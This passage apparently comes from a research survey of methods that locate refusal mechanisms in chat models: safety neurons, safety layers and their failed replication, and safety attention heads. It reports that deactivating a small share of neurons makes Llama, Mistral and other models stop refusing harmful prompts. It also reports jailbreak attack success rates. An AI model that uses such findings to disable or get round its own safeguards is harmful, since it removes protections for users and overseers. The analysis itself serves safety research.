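The approximation can be poor. If attention shifts between two tokens with almost identical value vectors, the score is high but the output barely changes. Changes in attention weights and in an MLP's output are also measured on different scales, yet the definition uses one threshold for both. This may have influenced one of the paper's main findings, that 77 per cent of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat are in attention. Yiran Zhao and colleagues explain the finding differently. They suggest that recognising a threat mostly requires understanding the prompt, which they associate with attention,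 and requires little retrieval of knowledge, which they associate with the MLP.

#### What happened when the neurons were off

Three chat models were tested with about 0.5 per cent of their neurons deactivated. In the table, attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful prompts, and capability is the average accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

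| Model | ASR: original | ASR: random neurons off | ASR: safety neurons off | Capability: original | Capability: random neurons off | Capability: safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

This is evidence that the neurons are necessary for refusal, and capability fell much less than in the weight-pruning experiments of Wei and colleagues. Yiran Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which would count gibberish as a failure to refuse, but a model that still solves nearly as many mathematics problems is probably not writing gibberish. The random control is weaker than it looks because most random neurons have low removal scores, so almost any selection of high-scoring neurons should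 do more damage. A harder test would deactivate neurons that score equally highly on harmless text.

Deactivating the safety neurons in the first 10 layers was enough to stop Llama-2 and Mistral almost completely from refusing, while Llama-3 required the first 16. When deactivation started from the last layer and moved backwards, refusals broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were off. Yiran Zhao and colleagues concluded that the early layers handle safety together. However, changing an early layer also alters the input to every later layer, so later layers could still be responsible for much of the refusal behavior.

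They also ran the method separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Typically less than 30 per cent of one language's safety neurons also appeared in another's, and they concluded that each language has its own safety neurons. But two random selections of 1 per cent would share only about 1 per cent of their members, so an overlap approaching 30 per cent is substantial. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages, supported by tests that activated and suppressed language-specific safety neurons. Both findings can hold if most of the selected neurons are specific to one language and a minority are shared.

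### Comparing a model before and after safety training

A neuron can be important on harmful prompts for reasons unrelated to safety training. Chen and colleagues therefore compare two versions of the same model, one trained only to follow instructions and the other given further safety training. For Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, they made the first version by supervised fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, then made the second from it by preference learning on about 42,500 examples about harmlessness.

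Chen and colleagues trained both versions with (IA)³, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a scaling factor for each MLP activation. Each neuron therefore has the same incoming and outgoing weights in both versions, so its activations can be compared. However, ordinary safety training can also change attention and the weights themselves, and they acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect the result.

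#### The change score

For neuron $i$, the *change score* is the root mean square difference between its activations in the two models:

$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{(1)}(t)-a_i^{(2)}(t)\right)^2}$$

The sum covers all $T$ tokens that the first model generated in response to the identification prompts. Both models process the same prompts and replies, so that differences in the text can't cause differences in activation. Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts and replies of up to 256 tokens, which gave around 40,000 activations per neuron.

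Squaring the differences keeps increases and decreases from canceling out. If safety training raises a neuron's activation by 0.3 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the neuron's score is 0.3. Most neurons hardly changed. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 of about 340,000 scored above 0.1. The largest changes were mostly in the deep layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, and in the first and last layers of Gemma.

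The score by itself is correlational. Preference learning might also change the length or formality of replies, and the neurons involved in those changes would score highly too. Chen and colleagues looked at which words the top neurons' output vectors promoted and found no safety-related vocabulary. One neuron's vector promoted words about food, another's promoted conjunctions, and another's promoted closing brackets.

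#### Dynamic activation patching

They tested the neurons with activation patching between the two models. Patching usually examines only the next token, but the safety of a reply can depend on what comes many tokens later, so they used *dynamic activation patching*, which repeats the procedure for every token. They ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and saved the activations of the selected neurons. Then they ran the other model on the same text with these activations copied in, added the token it produced to the text, and began again.

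Copying about 20,000 neurons (5.7 per cent of the total in Llama-2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma) recovered over 90 per cent of the safety-trained model's performance. Copying random neurons matched by layer had no effect. The effect weakened rapidly for sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, so the order of the ranking is also informative. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), the later conference version, renames the scoring method "inference-time activation contrasting" and keeps the main figures of 5 and 90 per cent.

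The 90 per cent figure varies with the model and test set. On BeaverTails, the main test set, Llama-2's average cost score (lower is safer) was −2.4 after instruction training, −12.0 after patching and −11.8 after safety training, so patching closed the whole gap between the instruction-trained and safety-trained models. It closed 97 per cent of the gap for Mistral and 81 per cent for Gemma. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, it closed between 71 and 82 per cent of the gap in the three models. These are still large effects, and patching barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text.

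The experiment shows that activations copied from the selected neurons are sufficient to make the patched model's replies safer. A complete safety-trained model runs alongside the patched one to calculate those activations at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons could calculate them by themselves. It also doesn't show that the safety-trained model would become unsafe without these neurons.

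#### Overlap with helpfulness

When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with training data about helpfulness, about 15,000 of the 20,000 selected neurons were also in the safety selection. Two random sets of that size in Llama-2 would share about 1,100 neurons. Rankings from training on reasoning or information extraction were much less similar to the safety ranking.

The shared neurons affected both helpfulness and safety. Copying their activations from a helpfulness-trained Llama-2 into the safety-trained one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and worsened its cost score by 9.7. Copying them in the opposite direction improved the cost score by 12.9 and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues think this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. In their view, helpfulness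 and safety depend on the same neurons but need different activations.

If that is right, "safety neuron" is a misleading name for much of the region, since a reply's safety depends partly on how active the neurons are. Some of the overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons could also simply reflect the style of the preferred replies, because both sets of data came from the same collection of conversations.

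### Reading neurons off a probe

Training a second version of a model just to find its safety neurons takes a lot of compute. Comparing one model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts takes less. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a prompt is harmful.

They record the outputs of the gate and up matrices and keep each neuron's highest value over all the tokens of a prompt. An average could hide a strong response to one revealing word. If $\tilde h_i(x)$ is this maximum for neuron $i$, the probe's estimate that prompt $x$ is harmful is

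$$p(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\tilde h_i(x)+b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and training sets the coefficients $w_i$ and $b$. A large positive $w_i$ means that high activity in neuron $i$ makes the probe more confident of harm. To make layers comparable, Behrouzi and colleagues convert each coefficient into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the layer's average:

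$$z_i=\frac{w_i-\mu}{s}$$

The method keeps neurons with a positive coefficient and a z-score above a threshold, which is 3 in the main experiments. If the coefficients followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would keep about 11 neurons from a matrix of 8,192.

The harmful prompts came from three public collections, and an equal number of harmless ones came from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions. The two groups therefore probably differ in subject and style as well as in harmfulness. A neuron that responds to talk of crime would help the probe tell them apart. A neuron that responds to the wording of exam questions might also help, but it would have a negative coefficient, and the method discards those.

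Behrouzi and colleagues applied the method to 14 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the selected neurons to improve refusals but didn't switch the neurons off or copy their activations, so the evidence that they selected the right neurons is correlational. As with the attention-head classifiers of Wei and colleagues, a probe can detect information that the model never uses when deciding whether to refuse.

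### TripWire's statistical filter

In *Tripwire*, Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and colleagues (2026) criticise probe-based selection. They discuss an earlier method by some of the *NeST* researchers, but the argument also applies to *NeST*. A layer has thousands of neurons and the probe often has fewer prompts to learn from, so many different sets of coefficients can fit the data equally well. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, the probe can give them coefficients of 2 and 0, or 1 and 1, and make identical predictions. A high coefficient may therefore be weak evidence about that particular neuron, and nothing limits the share of false selections. Behrouzi and colleagues themselves found that changing only the random seed used to train the probe changed some of the selected neurons.

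The probe also has no check for neurons that are important in general. Wei Zhao and colleagues instead test each neuron separately, using three sets of 200 prompts: harmful requests from HarmBench, ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and questions from MMLU. They define a neuron as *NeST* does, as a row of a gate or up matrix, but measure its activation at the last token of the prompt.

A neuron must pass three filters. Its average activation on harmful prompts, $\mu_h$, must first exceed its average on ordinary instructions, $\mu_s$. The difference must then be statistically significant according to Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally:

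$$t=\frac{\mu_h-\mu_s}{E},\qquad E^2=\frac{s_h^2}{n_h}+\frac{s_s^2}{n_s}$$

Here $E$ is the standard error of the difference, $s_h$ and $s_s$ are the standard deviations, and $n_h$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 neurons by this definition, so testing each one at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 53,000 false positives if none responded to harm.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* addresses this problem by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, comparing the $k$-th with a limit of $0.05\,k/m$, and accepting every neuron up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.06 and 0.4, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three. Under its assumptions, at most 5 per cent of the accepted neurons are false selections on average.

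The last filter removes neurons that are also active on ordinary tasks. If $\mu_u$ is the average activation on MMLU questions, the test uses the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\mu_u-\mu_s}{\mu_h-\mu_s}$$

and rejects a neuron if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. Suppose a neuron averages 0 on ordinary instructions and 2 on harmful requests. If it averages 0.4 on MMLU, $\rho$ is 0.2 and it stays. If it averages 1.6, $\rho$ is 0.8 and it goes.

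Wei Zhao and colleagues ranked the remaining neurons by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt activates a neuron more strongly than a random ordinary instruction does. They selected the top 1,000 or 2,500 across the whole model. Most of these neurons were in the middle and upper layers, and almost none were in the early layers that Yiran Zhao and colleagues had found important.

The statistical guarantee limits only "false selections", meaning selected neurons whose average activation does not really differ between the two sets of prompts. A neuron can differ without contributing to refusals. Wei Zhao and colleagues note that the two sets differ on almost every neuron. With 200 prompts in each set, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives $t=3$ and a p-value of about 0.003, but an AUROC of only about 0.58. The significance test therefore excludes few neurons, and the ranking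 and fixed budget mostly determine which ones are selected. The filter also tests each neuron separately, whereas the probe analyzes them jointly. This makes each score easier to interpret but doesn't separate harmfulness from topic.

#### Holding the neurons at their harmful values

In their causal test, Wei Zhao and colleagues held each of the identified neurons at its average activation on harmful prompts, rather than switching it off, while the model wrote its entire reply. They hoped this would trigger the refusals the model had already learned. They measured attack success rate (ASR) under four jailbreak attacks and the quality of ordinary replies on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks scored out of 10.

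| Model | Selection | Neurons held | ASR (%) | MT-Bench | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0 | 43.0 | 4.94 | 0.0 |
| | Probe | 3,589 | 3.3 | 4.23 | 8.8 |
| | TripWire | 2,503 | 0.8 | 4.31 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0 | 33.1 | 6.60 | 0.0 |
| | Probe | 10,811 | 0.1 | 4.08 | 50.0 |
| | TripWire | 2,500 | 0.3 | 4.85 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0 | 24.1 | 7.40 | 0.0 |
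| | Probe | 9,664 | 2.6 | 5.50 | 12.5 |
| | TripWire | 2,502 | 1.7 | 5.87 | 12.5 |

This is evidence of sufficiency. The over-refusal column is especially informative because the models started refusing harmless requests they had previously answered. The models still answered most such requests, so the signal makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it.

The comparison with the probe is less decisive. TripWire reached similar ASRs with fewer neurons, as intended, but the probe-based selections in the table are up to four times larger, and holding more neurons fixed should do more damage regardless of which neurons they are. A probe limited to its top 2,500 neurons might have performed just as well. On Llama-2, where the selection sizes are closest, the two selections gave similar MT-Bench scores and TripWire caused more over-refusal.

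### Perturbation probing and signed importance

Unlike the scores so far, Liu and colleagues' *perturbation probing* takes into account the direction in which a neuron pushes the model's reply. They start from their one-token measure of refusal, the gap $F$ between the average logits of refusal and compliance words. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector in the model's final matrix. Subtracting the average vector of the compliance words from that of the refusal words gives a direction $d_F$. The larger the final residual stream's component along $d_F$, the larger the gap.

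In this method, a neuron is one MLP activation, $a_n$, which scales a fixed column of the down matrix. The dot product of that column with $d_F$ is the neuron's *coupling*, $c_n$, which is positive if the column points towards refusal words and negative if it points towards compliance words. The model then reads each prompt twice, once in its original form and once in an altered form that weakens the tendency to refuse. If $\Delta a_n$ is the resulting change in activation, the neuron's *signed importance* is

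$$I_n=c_n\,\Delta a_n$$

Multiplying the change in activation by the coupling favours neurons that both respond to the alteration and affect the choice of words. For example, a neuron whose activation falls by 10 but whose coupling is 0.01 scores −0.1. It ranks below a neuron that scores −1.0 because its activation falls by only 2 but its coupling is 0.5. Liu and colleagues combine each neuron's scores from different prompts as a root mean square, which discards the sign before the final ranking. The sign of the coupling can still be used to interpret the selected neurons.

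Using 16 harmful prompts, the method selected 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, all from the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Twenty-two had positive couplings and 28 had negative ones. A neuron with a negative coupling can still support refusal, because its activation can be negative too.

#### The additivity assumption

Adding up the scores predicts how much the gap will change:

$$\Delta F\approx\sum_n c_n\,\Delta a_n$$

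The prediction treats each neuron as if it wrote directly to the final output, but later layers also use what a neuron adds and can strengthen or cancel it. The prediction therefore works only if the neurons' effects are nearly independent.

Liu and colleagues tested this by switching off neurons separately and in pairs. If neurons $i$ and $j$ change the gap by $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta F_j$ alone and by $\Delta F_{ij}$ together, the relative error is

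$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta F_{ij}-\Delta F_i-\Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

If removing one neuron lowers the gap by 2 and removing another lowers it by 3, additivity predicts that removing both will lower it by 5. Tests covered 105 pairs in four models. In Qwen3-4B, the average prediction error was about 2 per cent among neurons with measurable effects. The predicted effect of removing all 50 neurons together was within 4 per cent of the measured effect.

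The assumption held less well in Llama-3.2-3B, where the measured effect exceeded the prediction by 11 per cent for 50 neurons and by 37 per cent for 1,000. The pairwise test also can't show whether effects add up if refusal depends on thousands of neurons whose individual effects are too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

#### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Switching off the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the refusal gap by 64 per cent on the 16 original prompts and by 57 per cent on 200 HarmBench prompts. Switching off 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 per cent. In the reverse test, Liu and colleagues copied the neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones. This reproduced 89.5 per cent of the difference in the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts they tried.

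There is therefore evidence that the neurons this method finds are both necessary and sufficient, though the sufficiency test on actual replies was very small. Both results concern the opening words of the reply, and the neurons mainly affect how the model phrases a refusal.

The same study shows that a high score needs to be checked with a causal test. Liu and colleagues applied the method to seven other behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including sycophancy, choice of language, factual recall and arithmetic. It produced a list of 50 high-scoring neurons for each one, but switching them off had a large effect on sycophancy and none on the other six behaviours.

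#### The FFN/Skip ratio

To predict when the neurons will matter, Liu and colleagues compare what the last layer adds along $d_F$ with what was already in the residual stream. They call the MLP a feed-forward network (FFN) and the residual path a skip connection, so the measure is the *FFN/Skip ratio*:

$$\text{FFN/Skip}=\frac{|d_F\cdot \mathrm{FFN}_{last}|}{|d_F\cdot h_{last}|}$$

Here $\mathrm{FFN}_{last}$ is the last layer's contribution and $h_{last}$ is the residual stream that enters it. If the contribution measures 3 along $d_F$ and the incoming stream measures 6, the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means earlier layers have mostly determined the model's output, so removing MLP neurons should have less effect.

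Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in how much ablation reduced the refusal gap. The formula appears to cover only the MLP, but Liu and colleagues later describe the ratio as the last layer's total contribution, including signals that reach it through attention. A version restricted to the MLP accounted for only 52 per cent of the variation. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a sign that a behaviour depends on a few MLP neurons and a ratio below 0.2 as a sign that it doesn't, but they chose these cut-offs after seeing the results.

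Individual models can differ greatly from the trend. The ratio was 0.62 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.20 in Gemma-3-4B, yet ablation reduced the gap by 39 per cent in both. Ablation had no effect in Gemma-2-9B at any number of neurons tested. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an extra normalisation step in the model's layers.

They also compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its instruction and safety training. All the weight changes above their detection threshold were in attention, and none were in the 50 neurons they had selected. They infer that the training changed attention so that it sends safety-related signals through existing MLP neurons. Chen and colleagues could not have observed this, because their version of safety training changed only the MLP.

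## Safety layers: the method and the attempt to reproduce it

The methods described so far can select weights or neurons from anywhere in a model. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a single run of consecutive layers. They concluded that a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of a model is crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They called these *safety layers* and proposed freezing them during fine-tuning.

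Stage one of their method compares a model's activations on different prompts to get a rough range of layers. Stage two rescales the weights in that range and counts refusals to determine its boundaries. Zongmin Li and colleagues later tried both stages on the same four chat models but reproduced only the first.

### Stage one: comparing pairs of prompts

In stage one, the model reads 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, and the researchers save every layer's output vector at the last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt.

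The researchers then draw random pairs of questions. Some pairs contain two harmless questions, and others contain one harmless and one harmful question. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ for question $x$, the angle between the vectors of a pair is

$$\theta_\ell(x,y)=\arccos\frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot h_\ell(y)}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell(y)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. At each layer, the quantity of interest is the difference between the average angles of the two kinds of pair:

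$$G_\ell=\bar\theta_\ell(\text{harmless, harmful})-\bar\theta_\ell(\text{harmless, harmless})$$

Any two questions differ somewhat, and the subtraction is meant to remove that ordinary variation. If mixed pairs are 37 degrees apart on average and harmless pairs are 26, the gap is 11 degrees.

The gap stays close to zero in the first few layers, widens quickly in the middle of the model, and then levels off. The layers where it widens are the first estimate of the safety layers. Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* interpret this pattern as the early layers taking in the sentence, the middle layers detecting malicious intent, and the late layers analysing the meaning further.

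The estimate depends on where the gap grows rather than where it is large, because each layer adds to the residual stream. A difference that layer 8 introduces can still be present at layer 25, even if no layer in between has anything to do with safety.

A gap can also appear because the harmful questions are more varied than the harmless ones. Mixed pairs will then be further apart than harmless pairs even if the two groups have the same average vector. Comparing harmful questions with each other would reveal this, because those pairs would be the furthest apart. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies a similar analysis to models that also process images, uses a stricter rule for this reason or a similar one. A layer is a candidate only if mixed pairs are further apart than both harmless pairs and harmful pairs.

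### Whether safety training creates the gap

Shen Li and colleagues also ran the comparison on pretrained models that had not had safety training. According to Baek, the clear gap was absent in these models, which suggested that the safety layers come from safety training and are not a general property of language models. The comparison covered three of the four models because the developers of Phi-3 had not released a pretrained version.

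Later evidence complicates this. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Jungseob Lee, Dongyub Jude Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 on three pretrained models without safety training, and 0.946 to 0.976 on the safety-trained versions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So nearly all the information needed to tell the prompts apart was present before safety training.

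The two results are compatible because an angle and a probe measure different things. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt produce the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number is what the prompts have in common. The angle between them is 11 degrees. If the common part shrinks from 10 to 3, the angle grows to 37 degrees, although the difference between the vectors is the same. A probe that uses the second number separates the prompts perfectly in both cases. Safety training may therefore widen the angle by enlarging a distinction the pretrained model already makes, or by shrinking the common part, without creating the distinction.

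Jungseob Lee and colleagues also tried a classifier based only on which words each prompt contained. It reached an AUROC of about 0.84, so much of the distinction may not be about harm.

A difference in activations also doesn't show that the layers where it appears cause refusals. When Jungseob Lee and colleagues tested models that had lost almost all their refusals through further fine-tuning, the original probes still ranked harmful prompts higher than harmless ones at a rate well above chance. The models still represented the distinction but no longer acted on it. Stage one therefore needs support from a causal test, which stage two was supposed to provide.

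### Stage two: scaling a run of layers

Stage two multiplies all the weights in a run of layers by a constant $\alpha$ and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses. The idea is that over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, so strengthening the layers responsible for safety should produce more of it. Harmless prompts are probably also more convenient than harmful ones, because a safety-trained model already refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, which leaves little room for the count to rise.

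Let $R(i,j)$ be the number of refusals when layers $i$ to $j$ are scaled. The researchers start with the range from stage one and extend it by one layer at a time. With $\alpha$ above 1, they expect the count to rise as long as each added layer is a safety layer. Once they add a layer that has little to do with safety, they expect the count to fall, on the theory that amplifying other layers dilutes the contribution of the safety layers. The last safety layer is then the one at the peak:

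$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j} R(i,j)$$

If the count were 150 for layers 6 to 10, 180 for 6 to 11, 210 for 6 to 12 and 190 for 6 to 13, the upper boundary would be layer 12, where the count is highest. With $\alpha$ below 1, the boundary is instead where the count is lowest. The lower boundary can be adjusted in the same way.

This produced the following ranges:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of layers |
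|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

The nine safety layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat hold about 1.8 billion weights, more than a quarter of the model, whereas Wei and colleagues removed less than 3 per cent.

#### What scaling does to a layer

Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes its output by more than that constant. In the MLP, the gate, up and down matrices each contribute a factor, so scaling all three by 1.2 increases the output by roughly 1.2³, or 1.7 times. In attention, scaling the value and output matrices gives a factor of 1.44. Scaling the query and key matrices also makes the dot products 1.44 times larger, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. These changes compound over a run of seven or nine layers.

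A change in the refusal count may reflect general disruption to the model. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Hao Li, Lijun Li and colleagues (2025) scaled the weights of single layers in Llama 3 and found that many layers began to behave anomalously once the weights changed by more than 20 per cent. They took this as a sign that the model had become confused, and used only changes of 10 and 20 per cent.

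The dilution theory is also an assumption. Amplifying a layer that helps the model recognise the word "kill" might raise the number of refusals, and stage two would then count the layer as a safety layer even if it has no special role in safety.

### Stage one on ten datasets

Zongmin Li and colleagues repeated stage one following the original settings and code. They used the original harmful questions and nine more sets from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public collection of questions and answers sorted by type and severity of harm. All ten sets gave the same three phases at closely matching depths in all four models.

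This is good evidence that the pattern is not an accident of one list of questions, though the evidence is narrower than "ten datasets" suggests because nine of the ten came from one source. Zongmin Li and colleagues also used the same 100 harmless questions every time. If those questions differed from most other text, for example in length or subject, the gap would recur with every harmful set. The researchers also compared the curves by shape, without computing a boundary from each dataset and measuring how far it moved.

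### Stage two did not reproduce

Shen Li and colleagues had stated that each model begins its refusals with a few fixed phrases, but the published code for stage two did not include the part that decides whether a reply is a refusal. Zongmin Li and colleagues therefore used two methods to identify refusals in their replication. The first searched for refusal phrases, both the original examples and new ones. The second used GPT-4 Turbo to sort each reply into "refused", "followed the instruction" or "unclear".

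Using these judges, they tried to match the published baseline (the number of refusals before any scaling) and the published curve that determines the upper boundary, both on the original 731 prompts. They took the scaling constants from the original work and kept the lower boundary at its original starting value.

The baseline for Llama 2 could not be reproduced with either judge. For Llama 3, the refusal counts on the boundary curve differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3, with the constant at 0.8, the boundary should be at a minimum of the curve, but the lowest count seemed to come at the model's last layer instead of layer 15.

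#### How well the judges agreed with a human

A poor judge could explain such mismatches, so one of the researchers read 100 replies from each unscaled model and classified them by hand. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 replies and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is 0.8. If nearly all the replies are of one kind and the raters would agree on 82 by chance, the same 90 agreements give a kappa of 0.44.

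| Judge compared with the human | Gemma | Llama 3 | Phi-3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

For every model, GPT-4 agreed with the human more closely than keyword matching did. Keyword matching did worst on Gemma, where the keyword list included "unable" and "not able". A helpful answer can contain those words too, such as when it explains why a program is unable to close.

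Bad judging is unlikely to have caused the mismatch for Llama 2, because both judges agreed almost perfectly with the human on that model and still gave a baseline that differed from the published one. The cause is more likely how the replies were produced. A different prompt template, system prompt or sampling setting could change how often Llama 2 refuses harmless questions, and so could an error in either study.

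This check relied on one rater, an author of the replication, so nobody knows how often two humans would have agreed. A second rater would probably not have changed much, because it is fairly easy to decide whether a reply to a harmless question is a refusal. The more serious limit is that the replies all came from unscaled models. Stage two depends on judging scaled models, whose replies may be stranger and harder to classify.

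#### The boundary on other prompts

Zongmin Li and colleagues then tested whether stage two would give the same boundary with different prompts. They drew two new sets of 731 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 prompts for testing over-refusal, with equal numbers from each of its ten categories. They used GPT-4 as the judge.

Llama 2 had several peaks on the new sets instead of one. Across the datasets, its peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with the published boundary of 14. Llama 3's were at 13, 16 and 28, compared with 12. Gemma's curve on the original prompts was too smooth to locate a boundary precisely, and Phi-3 had no clear minimum on either new set. Zongmin Li and colleagues could not consistently locate the safety layers, and they concluded that the effect of scaling on over-refusal depends on the data.

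Some of this movement could be noise. If a model refuses about 30 per cent of 731 prompts, a new sample of prompts would typically change the count by about 12, up or down. Neighbouring points on a curve use the same prompts and tend to move together, but a peak only a few refusals above its neighbours could still shift by a layer or two. If the curve had one pronounced peak, noise would not easily move a boundary from layer 14 to layer 29. The plotted uncertainty covers only the replies that GPT-4 found unclear, so the curves don't show which peaks would appear again with a new sample.

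The replication fixed the lower boundary at its published value, which gave the method part of the answer in advance. The failure to find a stable upper boundary is therefore stronger evidence against the method. But the replication tested only the search for the upper boundary. The original procedure adjusts both ends of the range, and a different starting layer might have produced a different peak.

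The failure to reproduce the method's results is strong evidence that the published ranges should not be treated as established facts about these models. It is weaker evidence that the original measurements were wrong, because nobody outside the team can repeat them exactly without the original refusal judge. Zongmin Li and colleagues published their results at a conference in July 2026, and Shen Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

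### Whether the layers form one block

Stage two can only return a single unbroken run of layers. Two later studies scaled one layer at a time, which doesn't require that assumption. Hao Li and colleagues strengthened and weakened each layer by the same fraction $a$ and compared the numbers of refused harmless prompts, $c_\ell^{+}$ and $c_\ell^{-}$. Each layer's score is the larger of the results for the two fractions they tried:

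$$k_\ell=\max_{a\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_\ell^{+}(a)-c_\ell^{-}(a)}{a}$$

The highest-scoring layer was 13 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 13 is one layer above the published range of 6 to 12 for Llama 3, a small difference that could come from one study numbering layers from 0 and the other from 1. But the result does not independently support the range. Hao Li and colleagues, citing Shen Li and colleagues, assumed that the earlier layers lacked safety awareness and tested only from layer 11 upwards, so they could not have found a more sensitive layer between 6 and 10.

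Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, applied the same score to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and paid attention to its sign. The five layers with the largest effects were all in the middle of the model:

| Layer | Score | Effect of strengthening the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −170 | Fewer refusals |
| 10 | +180 | More refusals |
| 12 | −185 | Fewer refusals |
| 13 | +200 | More refusals |
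| 15 | +135 | More refusals |

The score for layer 12 corresponds to 37 fewer refusals when the layer's weights are multiplied by 1.2 than by 0.8. Scaling layer 13 had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction.

This agrees with the broad claim that refusal is most sensitive to the middle layers, but it undermines the search for a boundary. If someone extended a run of scaled layers through this model and the separate effects roughly added up, the count would fall at layer 8, rise at 10, fall at 12 and rise again at 13 and 15. Such a curve has several peaks, as Zongmin Li and colleagues saw in Llama 2 and Llama 3, and which peak is highest could easily depend on the prompts. The stage two rule would also treat layer 12 as unrelated to safety because it lowers the count, even though it has one of the strongest effects in the model.

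The explanation is not proven. Llama 3.1 is a later version of the model in the replication, and the effect of scaling several layers at once may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Researchers could test the explanation by scaling every contiguous range of layers on several sets of prompts, with one published judge. A 32-layer model has 528 such ranges to test for each scaling constant, which is feasible for models of this size.

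## Methods that find attention heads, learned features and circuits

A 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B has only 1,024 attention heads, so researchers can switch off each one in turn and measure its effect directly, without the shortcuts they need for weights and neurons. The harder problems are deciding what counts as an effect and what to do when several heads work together.

### Switching off one head at a time

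Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, define safety parameters as the parts of a model whose ablation most lowers the probability of refusing a harmful query. For a candidate part $\theta_C$, they write the effect as

$$\Delta p(\theta_C)=D_{KL}\big(p(R\mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p(R\mid x;\theta\setminus\theta_C)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $R$ is a refusal, $\theta$ is the full model and $\theta\setminus\theta_C$ is the model without the candidate part. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

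To score a head $h$, they compare the model's whole output distribution with and without it. They call the result *Ships*, for Safety Head Important Score:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(x,h)=D_{KL}\big(p(x;\theta)\,\|\,p(x;\theta\setminus h)\big)$$

Computing the score doesn't require the model to write a reply, so Zhou and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that generate full text after every ablation.

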